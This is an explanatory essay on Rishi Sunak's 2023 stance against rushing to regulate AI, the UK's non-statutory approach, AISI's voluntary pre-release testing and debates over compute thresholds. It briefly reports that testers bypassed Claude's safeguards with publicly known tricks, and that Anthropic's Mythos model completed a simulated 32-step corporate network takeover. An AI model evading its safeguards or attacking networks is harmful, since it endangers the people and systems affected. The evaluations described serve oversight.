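# Rishi Sunak's principle that the UK should not rush to regulate AI

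## What did Sunak say, and does he still hold to it?

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister of the United Kingdom from October 2022 to July 2024, set out his government's position on regulating artificial intelligence (AI) in a speech on 26 October 2023. He spoke at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and the government published the speech as *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", he said, calling this a point of principle. In practice, Britain would pass no new law aimed at AI for the time being. The government would instead fund its own team to test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

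ChatGPT had then been in public use for less than a year, and governments were still working out how to respond. Sunak described how he came to the subject in *AI's Mythos Moment*, a May 2026 episode of Tools and Weapons, a podcast hosted by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. He said the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had come to Downing Street together to tell him that their technology was improving faster than they had expected, and that political leaders would have to deal with the risks. The next day he told his staff that he wanted world leaders to meet about it. This led to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, which opened six days after his Royal Society speech.

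On the day Sunak gave his speech arguing against rushing to regulate AI, the government also published an analysis of the technology's dangers, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. *Rishi Sunak*, a report from that day in the London business newspaper City AM, describes a dossier that looked ahead to 2030 and covered risks ranging from bioweapons and election interference to rising unemployment. According to the dossier, an "existential threat" to humanity could not be ruled out.

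Sunak declined to rush into passing a statute, meaning an Act of Parliament. An Act can create duties that courts enforce, often backed by fines or a regulator's powers, and it stays in force until Parliament changes it. A minister or regulator can write guidance more quickly and revise it the next month, but a company that ignores it breaks no law unless an older Act already covers what the company did. Older Acts cover a good deal, since the regulators for data protection, medicines, communications and competition can all apply their existing laws to AI in their own fields. The law firm CMS, in its guide *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom*, finds no dedicated AI law in force and warns clients that regulators may be inconsistent in how or when they enforce existing laws. Governing AI through guidance, existing regulators and voluntary agreements is called the non-statutory approach.

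Members of the House of Lords described some of the practical difference in a debate on 4 June 2026, which Lord Holmes of Richmond opened by asking about the case for a cross-sector AI bill (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the transcript on Westminster Brief, one peer points out that the AI Security Institute (AISI), the testing body that Sunak founded, is only a unit within a government department, so a future government could shut it down overnight. The peer wanted an Act to make it independent. Lord Harper, who had served in Sunak's cabinet, wanted only a short Act that would require existing regulators to adopt a set of AI principles, without creating a new AI regulator.

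### Two reasons and a substitute

In the four-sentence passage on regulation, Sunak first refused to rush and then gave a reason of principle. He said that innovation was a hallmark of the British economy, and so "we will always have a presumption to encourage it, not stifle it". A presumption holds until somebody gives good enough grounds for dropping it. Sunak's reason therefore allows regulation but puts the burden of proof on whoever wants it, however much or little anyone knows about AI.

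The next sentence begins "And in any case", which marks a separate reason, one that applies even to listeners who don't especially value innovation. Sunak asked how anyone could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". This is a claim about competence, so unlike the presumption, it should weaken as knowledge improves.

Instead of legislating, he said, the government would build the capacity "to understand and evaluate the safety of AI models within government". He had already put £100 million into a taskforce, and he now announced an AI Safety Institute (today's AISI) to examine new types of AI for everything from bias to the most extreme risks. As a substitute for law, this mainly addresses his second reason, because the more the institute learned from testing, the weaker the argument from ignorance would become. The presumption would remain unless the testers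 found something bad enough to outweigh it.

Just before this passage, Sunak made points that sound like the start of a case for regulation. He said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, that even they did not always fully understand what their models could become capable of, and that they had incentives to build the best models quickest. He said governments should not "rely on them marking their own homework", and that only nation states had "the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe".

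The two statements are consistent if Sunak was objecting to self-assessment and not to the lack of legal duties. Outside examiners can replace self-assessment with or without an Act, but without legal powers they need each company's permission, which it can refuse. Sunak more or less acknowledged this when he told the audience that the companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models".

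### "Not yet" or "no"?

It is hard to tell from the speech alone whether Sunak meant to regulate AI later or not at all. Within a few seconds he used "not to rush" and "yet", which suggest that he expected to regulate eventually, and "principle" and "always", which suggest that he didn't.

His answers to reporters that day, which City AM carried, lean towards delay. He repeated both reasons and praised the British habit of "principles-based, proportionate" regulation. He said the government should "first build the understanding" and move to "something more practical down the line", once it knew exactly what it was dealing with. The second step is loosely defined. "Something more practical" need not be an Act of Parliament, and a government that waits for exact knowledge of a fast-moving technology may wait a very long time. Peter Kyle, the Labour opposition's spokesman on science and technology,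 complained that he had still seen no concrete proposals for regulating the most powerful models. ITPro's *Rishi Sunak's stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* contrasted the speech with calls from firms across the sector for clarity and oversight.

Sunak took the dangers of AI seriously, though his line about not rushing can suggest otherwise when quoted on its own. He told the Royal Society that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, that criminals could exploit it for cyber-attacks and fraud, and that in the "most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of it completely. Heale (2023), in the Spectator piece *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, thought "Dr Doom" an apt nickname for him at certain points. The UK government later called the address "a landmark speech" and quoted the line "the future of AI is safe AI" in its response to the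 consultation on its 2023 white paper on AI regulation.

If anything, some reporters made him sound more alarmed than he was. City AM and the Associated Press article *UK PM Sunak warns against rush to regulate AI* (Chan, 2023) both reported him as saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the official text, he was quoting a statement by hundreds of AI experts. He then said that people need not lose sleep over this "right now" and that some experts think it will never happen. His own position was that leaders had to act even on an unlikely risk because the consequences would be so serious.

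Sunak left room for regulation later, so it is also a misreading to say he ruled it out for good. UKTN (2023) reported that he spoke of the need for regulatory "guardrails" around the time of the G7 summit in Japan in May 2023. PoliticsHome's *AI Minister Warns Regulation Must Move Faster Than Online Safety Bill* reported that in the week of the speech his own minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, insisted that the government must draw up AI safety regulation faster than it had passed the Online Safety Bill, which dated back to David Cameron's premiership and had only just become law. GZERO Media's *The UK is plotting to regulate AI* cites Bloomberg News sources who said that, six months after Bletchley, officials had begun drafting legislation to deal with the most potent dangers. Sunak lost the July 2024 general election before his government published any such bill, so nobody can say whether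 he would have gone through with it.

### Since he left office

In October 2025 Sunak, still a member of Parliament, became a paid senior adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic. He would advise on global strategy and on economic and geopolitical trends, not on British policy, according to SiliconANGLE's *Former UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak joins Microsoft and Anthropic* (2025). The committee that vets former ministers' jobs barred him from using privileged information and, until two years after he left office, from contacting British officials on either company's behalf. He said he would give the salary to the Richmond Project, a numeracy charity he and his wife founded. The jobs cannot explain his reluctance to legislate, which predates them by two years. But they tie him to two companies that binding regulation would affect, which is relevant to judging what he has said since.

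Sunak made the bluntest of his later statements in November 2025, a month after the appointments. "The right thing to do here is not to regulate," he told the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson at a conference (Olson, 2025, *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*). He said that companies like OpenAI were "working really well" with the researchers in London who tested their models. When Olson said that the companies were cooperating voluntarily and might change their minds, he replied, "So far we haven't reached that point, which is positive" (quoted in the version that the Indian newspaper Mint ran as *Soft-pedalling AI regulation is like playing with fire*, 2025).

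Olson calls this a U-turn by a man who once wanted Britain to be the "home of AI safety regulation". That seems half right, because Sunak had already declined to legislate at the Royal Society, where he offered voluntary testing instead. But his objection in 2023 was to rushing to regulate, and by 2025 he opposed regulation itself. His reason also changed, at least in the remarks Olson quotes, from how little anyone understood AI to the good conduct of the companies. That conduct can stop, however. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported for Semafor that in September 2026 Anthropic, one of the two companies Sunak advises, declined to submit its latest model to the British institute for testing.

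In an interview with the parliamentary magazine The House in spring 2026, Sunak still held to his presumption in favour of innovation. His regret about his time in office was that he had not spoken to the country more about the coming change. He noted that his Labour successor, Keir Starmer, had largely kept to his hands-off approach. He also worried that if Western publics went on distrusting AI, its benefits would never arrive, because it would "either be regulated or banned or just not adopted". He was thus counting regulation among the things that might go wrong. The interviewer, Elliott, describes him in *Rishi Sunak On AI* as "paid to keep the regulators at bay", which goes further than the published terms of his jobs.

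He sounded rather different in the May 2026 conversation with Smith, whose company is one of the two that employ him. Anthropic had recently built a model called Mythos that was so good at finding software flaws that the company gave access only to selected organisations, so that defenders could prepare. For the first half of the conversation, Sunak defended his old decision more firmly than he had when he made it. He said he had wanted testing before release, "but I'm not going to pass any more rules or laws to stop AI". He described AISI as a technical body, not a regulator, and said companies shared their models because they knew its staff would not use it "as a stick to beat them". He criticised the European Union for taking a "multi-hundred page, top-down approach" to a brand new technology when nobody really knew how it would develop, which is almost the same argument from ignorance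 he made at the Royal Society. He remembered the history as a little simpler than it was, and did not mention taking a more practical step later or officials drafting a bill.

Smith then suggested that relying on companies' good nature and one government's ability to catch a problem in time would not last. Sunak agreed, saying, "We probably can't just have an ad hoc approach to this anymore." He said that, at a bare minimum, there had to be a threshold for which developers were covered. Those developers should submit their frontier models to an independent, credible expert body, preferably one with links to government so it could draw on the security services' knowledge. He pointed out that nobody had yet codified any of this or specified who would decide which people got access to a model like Mythos.

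Sunak called for "guidelines, guardrails" and "a framework", which politicians would work out in the usual way and would have to keep revising as the technology changed. He did not ask for a statute, and either a voluntary code or an Act could fit his description. But a threshold and a requirement to submit models have little effect on a company that refuses to comply, and without a law a government can only try to persuade it. Sunak described most of what a testing law would contain, but left out the part that would make it binding. It is also unclear whether he meant Britain, since Smith had been talking about the lack of such a law in the United States.

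A remark in the Lords debate of 4 June suggests that Sunak still held to the principle. Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer pressing her own government to act, said that he had "counselled caution as recently as last week" about Britain being a first mover, though she did not quote him. If she was right, he was still advising Britain against going first within weeks of telling Smith that an ad hoc approach would no longer do. He does not appear to have spoken publicly about AI law since then. dpa-AFX's *Britischer Ex-Premier Sunak* (2026) reported in November that he was arguing against a new debate on Brexit.

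## How did the principle shape Britain's rules on AI?

Seven months before Sunak spoke at the Royal Society, his government had chosen not to legislate on AI. On 29 March 2023 his science secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented Parliament with *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper, which is a statement of policy that ministers publish before acting on it. In the foreword, Donelan wrote that the government did not intend to introduce new legislation at first because "rushing to legislate too early" would risk burdening businesses. An earlier review by Sir Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, supported her view by warning that hasty rules could stifle innovation.

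Both reasons Sunak later gave were already in the white paper. Ministers argued that onerous new requirements could hold back innovation. They also noted that researchers had reached no consensus on how foundation models worked, what risks they posed or even what they could do. (Developers train these large models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, on vast amounts of data, and other companies adapt them to many tasks.) In July 2023 Sunak told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that the government could probably do "lots of this without legislation". He said it could start by getting access to the models and evaluating their safety. The outline of his October plan was therefore public by the summer, although he has since described it as a decision he made around the testing institute.

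The speech made the policy sound firmer by presenting a provisional approach as a matter of principle. In March, ministers had described the non-statutory approach as a first stage, which they expected to follow with a legal duty on regulators. They had also suggested a possible law requiring developers to report models above a certain size. Sunak mentioned neither idea at the Royal Society. He can take credit for announcing AISI and for a phrase that ministers later quoted in official policy, but the government had decided to rely on existing regulators and do without a statute before he gave the speech.

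### Principles without a statute

The white paper gave regulators five principles to apply across the economy:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** AI systems should work reliably, and the people responsible for them should keep checking for risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People should be able to find out when an organisation uses AI and, to a degree that suits the risk, how the system reaches its decisions.
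- **Fairness.** AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance.** It should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its life.
- **Contestability and redress.** People should be able to challenge a harmful decision.

Existing regulators were to interpret these principles in their own fields, mostly by writing guidance, and to enforce them with the powers they already had. The principles created no new rights and no new routes to compensation.

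Ministers wanted to regulate how people used AI rather than the technology itself. Their example was a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop, which they thought should not face the same rules as similar software used in medical diagnosis. Regulating uses also meant they didn't need a rigid legal definition of AI, which might soon have become outdated.

A dozen regulators might interpret the same five principles differently, or a risk might emerge that none of them covered. Businesses had complained about this when ministers first proposed the scheme in 2022, with only a small coordinating team. The white paper therefore added central functions inside government. Officials would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, look for new ones, help regulators with guidance and check whether the arrangement was working, but would not regulate anyone themselves.

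The government proposed a legal duty in case the voluntary approach proved too weak. Some regulators had told it that they lacked a statutory basis for considering the principles. Ministers said they expected to require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles when parliamentary time allowed. The duty would have bound regulators, not the companies building AI. A regulator would have had to show that it had taken each principle into account, though it could still decide that its sector needed no action. Ministers also said they would drop the duty if the voluntary approach worked.

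### A hiring tool, and the model underneath it

The white paper illustrates the system with a fictional recruitment firm that uses AI to shortlist job applicants. If the software marks down applicants from certain groups, the firm may be breaking the Equality Act 2010, which the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces. The software also handles personal data, so the firm must comply with data protection law, enforced by the Information Commissioner's Office. A third body inspects employment agencies. Under the new framework, the three would work together on guidance for the firm about what checks to make on its suppliers, how to look for bias and how applicants could challenge a rejection.

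Leaving a hiring tool to existing regulators seems reasonable, because discrimination is already illegal and those regulators know the field better than a new AI authority would. This works less well when the fault lies in the model that somebody else used to build the tool.

Ministers worked through that case in February 2024 in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the UK government's response to the consultation on its white paper. A fictional accountancy firm buys a shortlisting tool from a British software company, which built it on a foundation model that a developer abroad had trained on biased employment records. A well-qualified applicant, Ms Smith, is rejected and brings a discrimination claim, and the investigation shows that the tool discriminates. The law would usually hold the accountants liable, even though they had no good way of finding or fixing the flaw.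 It might hold the software company liable in limited circumstances, but would have trouble doing the same to the model's developer.

The same flaw could also be in hospital software, and different regulators would come across it separately. In the response, ministers accepted that many regulators could struggle to enforce existing rules against the companies that design and train the most powerful models. They had already written in March 2023 that large language models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit, but had decided it was premature to take specific action on them.

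### The bill that MPs asked for

In August 2023 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, asked the government to legislate on AI before the next election. Its report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), accepted that relying on existing regulators was a sensible place to start, but called for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the coming session of Parliament. At a minimum, the bill would contain the duty on regulators that ministers had already said they expected to introduce.

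Much of the committee's case was about the calendar. An election was due, and the MPs reckoned that a government which missed this session could not pass a new law until late 2025. By then companies might be treating the European Union's AI Act as the standard, and Britain would find it hard to displace. They thought a bill would help Sunak's ambition to lead the world on AI governance. (Their date now looks optimistic, since late 2025 came and went without a British AI Act.)

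The UK government announced its plans for that session in *The King's Speech 2023* (2023) on 7 November, twelve days after Sunak's speech. The plans included no AI bill, and the one sentence on AI safety promised that Britain would continue to lead international discussions. The committee complained the next day in a statement that Wired-Gov published as *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023).

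The King did, however, announce a legal framework for self-driving vehicles. British road law works by licensing human drivers, and ministers had acknowledged in the white paper that regulators alone could not adapt it to software. They were willing to legislate here, where the gap in the law was obvious and an industry was waiting for Parliament to fill it. They had also identified a gap around general-purpose models, but preferred to wait before legislating on those.

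### When would ministers legislate?

In the February 2024 response, ministers gave regulators £10 million to build up technical expertise and tools. The sum was small for the job, as it was a tenth of what Sunak had put into his testing taskforce and several regulators had to share it. Ministers also asked some regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. Each was to describe the risks in its sector, what it was doing about them, whether it had the necessary skills and what it would do over the next year. Ministers promised to look for gaps in regulators' powers. They kept the statutory duty under review and said the regulators' plans would help them decide.

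The response went further on the most capable models than Sunak had at the Royal Society. Ministers quoted his line about not rushing to regulate, but they also wrote that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country once understanding of risk has matured". They sketched rules that would place new duties only on the few companies developing the most powerful general-purpose systems. The government might decide which systems were covered by combining the amount of computing power used in training with the results of tests for risky abilities, and might move the thresholds as the technology changed.

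Ministers also set out when they would consider new rules. Existing protections would have to be inadequate, and a targeted measure would have to be available to reduce the risk. Ministers would also have to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary commitments effectively, and conclude that existing legal powers could not deal with the problem. Finally, they would have to be confident that the new rules would cut the risk significantly without unduly harming innovation or competition.

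The list of conditions settles part of what the speech left unclear, because it shows that the government has not ruled out legislation. But the conditions are demanding. All of them must be met at once, none has a number or a date attached, and the ministers who would rather not legislate judge whether they have been met. Even if a company broke its promises, ministers could decide against a law because they thought it would hold back innovation too much.

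In its final report, in May 2024, the Commons committee again endorsed the sector-by-sector approach, according to Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. It also wanted the next government to tell Parliament every quarter whether the criteria for legislating had been met, according to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

### Testing by agreement

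The body Sunak set up instead of passing a law originally had a different purpose. When the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, the money was for computing infrastructure and for buying AI for public services, according to the Commons committee. In June the government appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce and told it to research AI safety. By October Sunak was presenting the £100 million as "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world". The taskforce became AISI the following month.

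AISI was to test advanced models, do research and share information. Ministers did not intend it to certify any model as safe, because they doubted that the available tests could prove safety. If its staff found a dangerous ability in a model, they would discuss safeguards with the developer and alert the rest of government. AISI could not order a company to delay a release.

The companies agreed to their side of the bargain at the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from 2 November, lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI alongside ten countries and the European Union. China, which Sunak had invited to the summit, is not on the list. The government later told Parliament that the companies had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing"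 of their next models. It also welcomed commitments that companies made at the summit to let AISI test frontier models before release.

How much testers could learn depended on the meaning of "appropriate". A tester who gets a finished model for three days can learn much less than one who has it for a month, with the safeguards switched off and help from the developer's engineers. The published wording does not specify which kind of access the companies had promised. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, was one of three civil society representatives present. She praised the commitments on testing, but told reporters that governments risked entrenching "the dominance of a handful of private actors" (Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023)). Ministers wrote in the February 2024 response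 that commercial incentives might not always match the public good, and that voluntary arrangements would be much harder to run if more companies began building such models.

AISI's testing started slowly. It had begun by February 2024, but in April Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have allowed anything close to testing before release. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models without such testing.

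Access improved later that year. AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October, and OpenAI's o1 before its release in December. The testers found that people could often get around Claude's safeguards using publicly known tricks. In September 2025 OpenAI described a closer arrangement, in which it gave AISI's staff non-public information about its defences against biological misuse. They sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI fixed some of them. An inspector with a warrant would probably not get much more out of a company, and this is the best evidence for Sunak's view that developers cooperate more readily with a technical body than with an enforcer.

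A company's cooperation could vary from one model to the next. Google DeepMind had been the most forthcoming developer in early 2024, but Time reported in August 2025 that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing it.

AISI's evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos, published in April 2026, helps show what the access is worth. The institute tested the model on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack took 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to carry it out. Mythos completed the attack in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. The simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected one. The government was thus able to measure a serious new danger without relying on the developer's word, as Sunak had promised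 in 2023. But Anthropic itself decided to restrict access to Mythos, and AISI could not have stopped the company from selling it to everyone.

Five months later, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI, according to Semafor. A parliamentary committee also found in 2026 that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access. Anthropic's refusal is directly relevant to the February 2024 condition about voluntary commitments because the company had been one of AISI's closest partners.

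## Must a technology be understood before it can be regulated?

Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood. Written out in steps, the argument behind the question is roughly this:

1. Lawmakers cannot write sensible laws for a technology that nobody fully understands.
2. Nobody yet fully understands AI.
3. So lawmakers cannot yet write sensible laws for AI, and should wait until they know more.

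AI was not fully understood in October 2023 and still isn't, but the premise that a technology must be fully understood before it can be regulated is too strong. Bayer sold aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Medicines regulators still ask for trials showing that a drug does more good than harm, rather than a full account of how it works. Sunak's government also accepted that some older laws made sense for AI.

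It is easier to defend the weaker premise that a law will probably be bad if its content depends on facts lawmakers don't have. But this premise counts against only some laws, and somebody has to work out which. Sunak's conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that waiting helps. For that to be true, understanding would have to catch up with the technology before too much went wrong or became hard to undo.

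### The case for waiting

Early rules can build in assumptions that soon prove wrong. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, it tied most duties to a system's intended purpose, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers. ChatGPT, released the next year, had no single purpose, so legislators had to add separate rules for general-purpose models before they passed the Act in 2024.

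The EU then found its timetable too ambitious. In July 2026, days before many of the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems were due to start, an amendment put them off to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month. Companies that had ignored the deadline gained an advantage over those that had spent money early to meet it. This is decent evidence for Sunak's side, but the EU only postponed the duties, and it managed to amend the Act within two years of its taking effect. The delay also concerned particular uses of AI, which Britain leaves to existing regulators, so it is weak evidence of how a short law on frontier developers would have fared.

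Defenders also worry about small firms, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If a set of safety documents cost £200,000 to prepare, that would be a tenth of annual revenue for a company with sales of £2 million, but negligible for Google. Lawmakers can avoid much of this burden on small firms by covering only the largest developers, as ministers suggested in February 2024. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues that such a law could even reduce the burden on everyone else, because officials could ask a few frontier companies once to make their models resist misuse, instead of asking thousands of businesses that use those models and cannot fix them.

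Business opinion in 2023 was mixed. The CBI (2023), Britain's main business lobby, welcomed Sunak's confirmation that he would not rush to regulate, but in the same statement it asked for "immediate effective governance" and wanted ministers to put as much energy into the white paper as into the Bletchley summit. Amanda Brock, who runs OpenUK, which promotes open technology, told ITPro that Sunak was right and that Britain might avoid the mistakes of Europe's "rush to control". She too wanted principles-based regulation to follow.

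ITPro's evidence that Sunak was defying the demands of business is weaker than its headline suggests. The article cites one survey in which 99% of European business and IT professionals worried about attackers exploiting AI, and another in which 59% of European executives were seriously concerned about the risks of adopting it. People can have both worries without wanting legislation. The clearest call for legislation in the article came from the Trades Union Congress, which represents workers. Its assistant general secretary, Kate Bell, wanted new employment law so that workers and employers would "know where they stand".

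Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has called the choice between AI regulation and innovation a false dichotomy and said that "right-size regulation" is good for innovators, investors, citizens and consumers (Hogg, 2025, *‘Complete nonsense’ to choose between AI innovation and regulation*, Fortune). In 2023 he introduced a private member's bill on AI, meaning one brought by a parliamentarian who is not a minister. Such bills rarely become law without the government's help. His expired before the 2024 election, and he introduced a second version afterwards.

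Holmes's argument for "right-size" regulation answers Sunak's presumption in favour of innovation more than his argument from ignorance. Holmes is surely right that some rules help a market, since a hospital will buy software more readily if it knows who is liable when the software fails. But his argument depends mostly on the rules being the right size, and Sunak could agree with it and reply that nobody yet knew what that size was.

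### What people already knew

Brent Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, disputed the claim that AI is not yet well understood. The University of Oxford published his comments in *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) on the day of the speech. He called Sunak's view "overly bleak" because it ignored years of research into how AI works and into its social and ethical risks. He thought that governments that waited until the effects were clear could only regulate "reactively", cleaning up harms without questioning the business models that produced them.

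Mittelstadt's precedents were laws against discrimination and the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which already had rules on automated processing. Legislators wrote both by deciding what they wanted to protect, without needing to predict which machines might threaten it. These are good examples, but a defender of Sunak can use them too, because Britain already had both kinds of law, and they do much less about a dangerous ability in a general-purpose model.

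The two sides were partly talking about different things. In 2023, researchers knew a fair amount about biased hiring software and wrongful refusals of credit, but much less about whether the next model would help someone build a weapon. Matthias Holweg, another of the Oxford academics, thought fears of AI escaping control were misplaced and wanted systems that decide who gets finance or education to be checked before launch. Limited understanding was a weak argument against regulating those uses, though it had some force for frontier AI.

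Sunak wanted the government to understand AI before it legislated, but Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, thought a government might have to legislate to gain that understanding. He doubted that anyone could learn much about long-term risks without data, and pointed to the robotaxis then driving around San Francisco, which occasionally behaved dangerously. He said independent researchers should study the records, and if the companies would not share them, "there may be a need for regulation".

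### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked in the Technology Policy Unit at Aston University, described the general problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To prevent a technology from doing harm, people need to foresee the harm and be able to change the technology. Early on they can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. Later they can see the effects, but by then businesses, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and change has become "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming".

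Sunak's argument covers the risk of acting before anyone knows enough, but not the loss of control while a government waits. A hospital that has rebuilt its appointment system around one company's model, for example, cannot easily stop using that model, even if a regulator later finds a serious fault in it.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, traces early ignorance about a technology to the fact that its effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. Some of the knowledge that Sunak was waiting for would therefore come from the same process that makes control harder. For example, AISI can measure a model's hacking skill before release, but it can't measure in a laboratory what ten years of chatbots will do to schools.

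The dilemma doesn't show that governments should regulate early, because if they cannot foresee a technology's effects, an early rule may prevent the wrong thing. Collingridge favoured reversible decisions, technologies flexible enough to alter, and a process that finds mistakes quickly, while they are still easy to correct. He did not conclude that society should block new technologies until somebody proves them safe. Genus and Stirling review his work alongside present-day concerns about responsibility and accountability in innovation in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

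By that standard, Sunak's institute was sensible because it could find mistakes early. His refusal to legislate is harder to judge. It kept the law flexible, since ministers had no statute to undo, but it gave them no way to make a company change its plans if the testers found something wrong.

### Which laws need how much knowledge?

"Regulation" covers rules that demand very different amounts of foresight. The table starts with those that need the least.

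| Possible law | What lawmakers must know first | Does ignorance rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting: developers tell a public body about serious failures | Which harms are serious enough to report | No |
| Access for testers: developers submit models before release | Which developers to cover, and what testers need | No |
| Liability: developers pay for certain harms | Who can best prevent the harm or insure against it | Mostly not |
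| Risk management: developers assess and reduce dangers | How to tell a real assessment from a paper exercise | In part |
| Licensing: no release without official approval | What evidence should be enough for approval | Largely |
| Fixed technical limits: no model may exceed a set measurement | Which measurement tracks danger, and at what level | Yes, for now |

Incident reporting is the clearest counterexample to Sunak's first premise, because lawmakers can require it without knowing why models fail. They do need to define a serious incident, and could base the definition on deaths, large financial losses or a model acting outside its operator's control. The reports would also help to explain the failures.

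A law giving testers access to models would have required little that Sunak had not already requested. Companies had agreed to let AISI test their models, so both sides evidently had some idea of what testing involved. Ritchie makes a similar point about the commitments companies made at a later summit in Seoul to identify and manage risks, test models before deployment and be open with governments about this work. He proposes that Britain enforce these commitments.

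A promise can be vaguer than a law, because a company that breaks a law may face a fine rather than just bad press, and it deserves to know beforehand what the law requires. Parliament has dealt with this problem before by passing a broad duty and leaving regulators and courts to fill in the detail. Since 1974 British employers have had to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the duty covers machines invented since then.

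Sunak himself raised a more serious objection, that legal powers would make companies less forthcoming. To address this, Ritchie suggests keeping AISI separate from any regulator, with strict limits on what the two may share, which might work. But the objection is about incentives, and would stand even if everybody understood AI perfectly. The same is true of later ministers' argument that a British law could lose the country access to foreign models.

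Liability rules can make sense for a technology that nobody fully understands, though they work less well. Courts decide liability after the harm, when they have facts to look at, so Parliament need not predict each failure. But a claimant will struggle to prove that a developer was careless if nobody can explain what the model did. Parliament could make developers pay for some harms even when they weren't careless, but small developers might then be unable to buy insurance, because insurers don't understand the risk either.

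Rules that can be written with little knowledge of a technology usually do little to guarantee its safety. A company could report every incident, admit every tester and still release a dangerous model. At the event where Holmes spoke, Lord Clement-Jones, a peer with his own AI bill, recommended moving faster towards international standards such as ISO 42001, which several companies had already adopted. Navrina Singh, whose company Credo AI sells governance software, doubted that such a framework could reveal what was happening inside a company's AI operations. She said that a firm that only wanted to tick the box had already lost.

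### A threshold of 10^26

On 30 October 2023, four days after Sunak's speech, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which can be used to test the claim that technical rules date quickly. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required the US commerce secretary to make developers of certain powerful models report to the government on their training plans, their protections against theft of the finished model, and the results of their safety tests. For the time being, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning single arithmetical steps such as multiplications. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

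Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would take about eleven and a half days to reach the threshold for models, 10^26 operations. At a more realistic 40% of capacity, it would take about 29 days.

The threshold uses computing power as a stand-in for danger, but computing power becomes a less reliable measure of danger as developers get better at training. Suppose, for illustration, that each year developers can reach the same ability with a third of the computing power needed the year before. If training a model took 10^26 operations in 2023, training an equally capable one in 2026 would take about 3.7 × 10^24. That is less than a twentieth of the threshold, so the developer would not have to report the new model.

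A threshold of 10^26 training operations, which officials designed to catch the most powerful models of 2023, would have missed several of the leading models of 2026. In December 2026 Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used "considerably less", according to a passage quoted by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The user adds that the figure includes the later stages of training. However, one reply to the post argued that Anthropic's largest models may well have exceeded the threshold.

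Defenders of Sunak can fairly say that the figure in Biden's order was out of date within three years, but critics can reply that Biden's officials had expected this. The order applied the figure only until the commerce secretary defined better conditions, and required the secretary to update those "as needed on a regular basis". The separate duty to report computing clusters would also have helped the government keep track of the largest companies, although it would not have produced test results for each model.

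An Act of Parliament could work in the same way, with the duty in the Act and the number in regulations, which ministers can change more quickly. But Parliament would give up some control over whom the law covers. Revising the number also gets harder as more efficient methods spread. If officials cut it to 4 × 10^24 to cover an efficient developer, they would also cover a less efficient one that had used the same computing power to build a much weaker model. At some point they would need a different measure.

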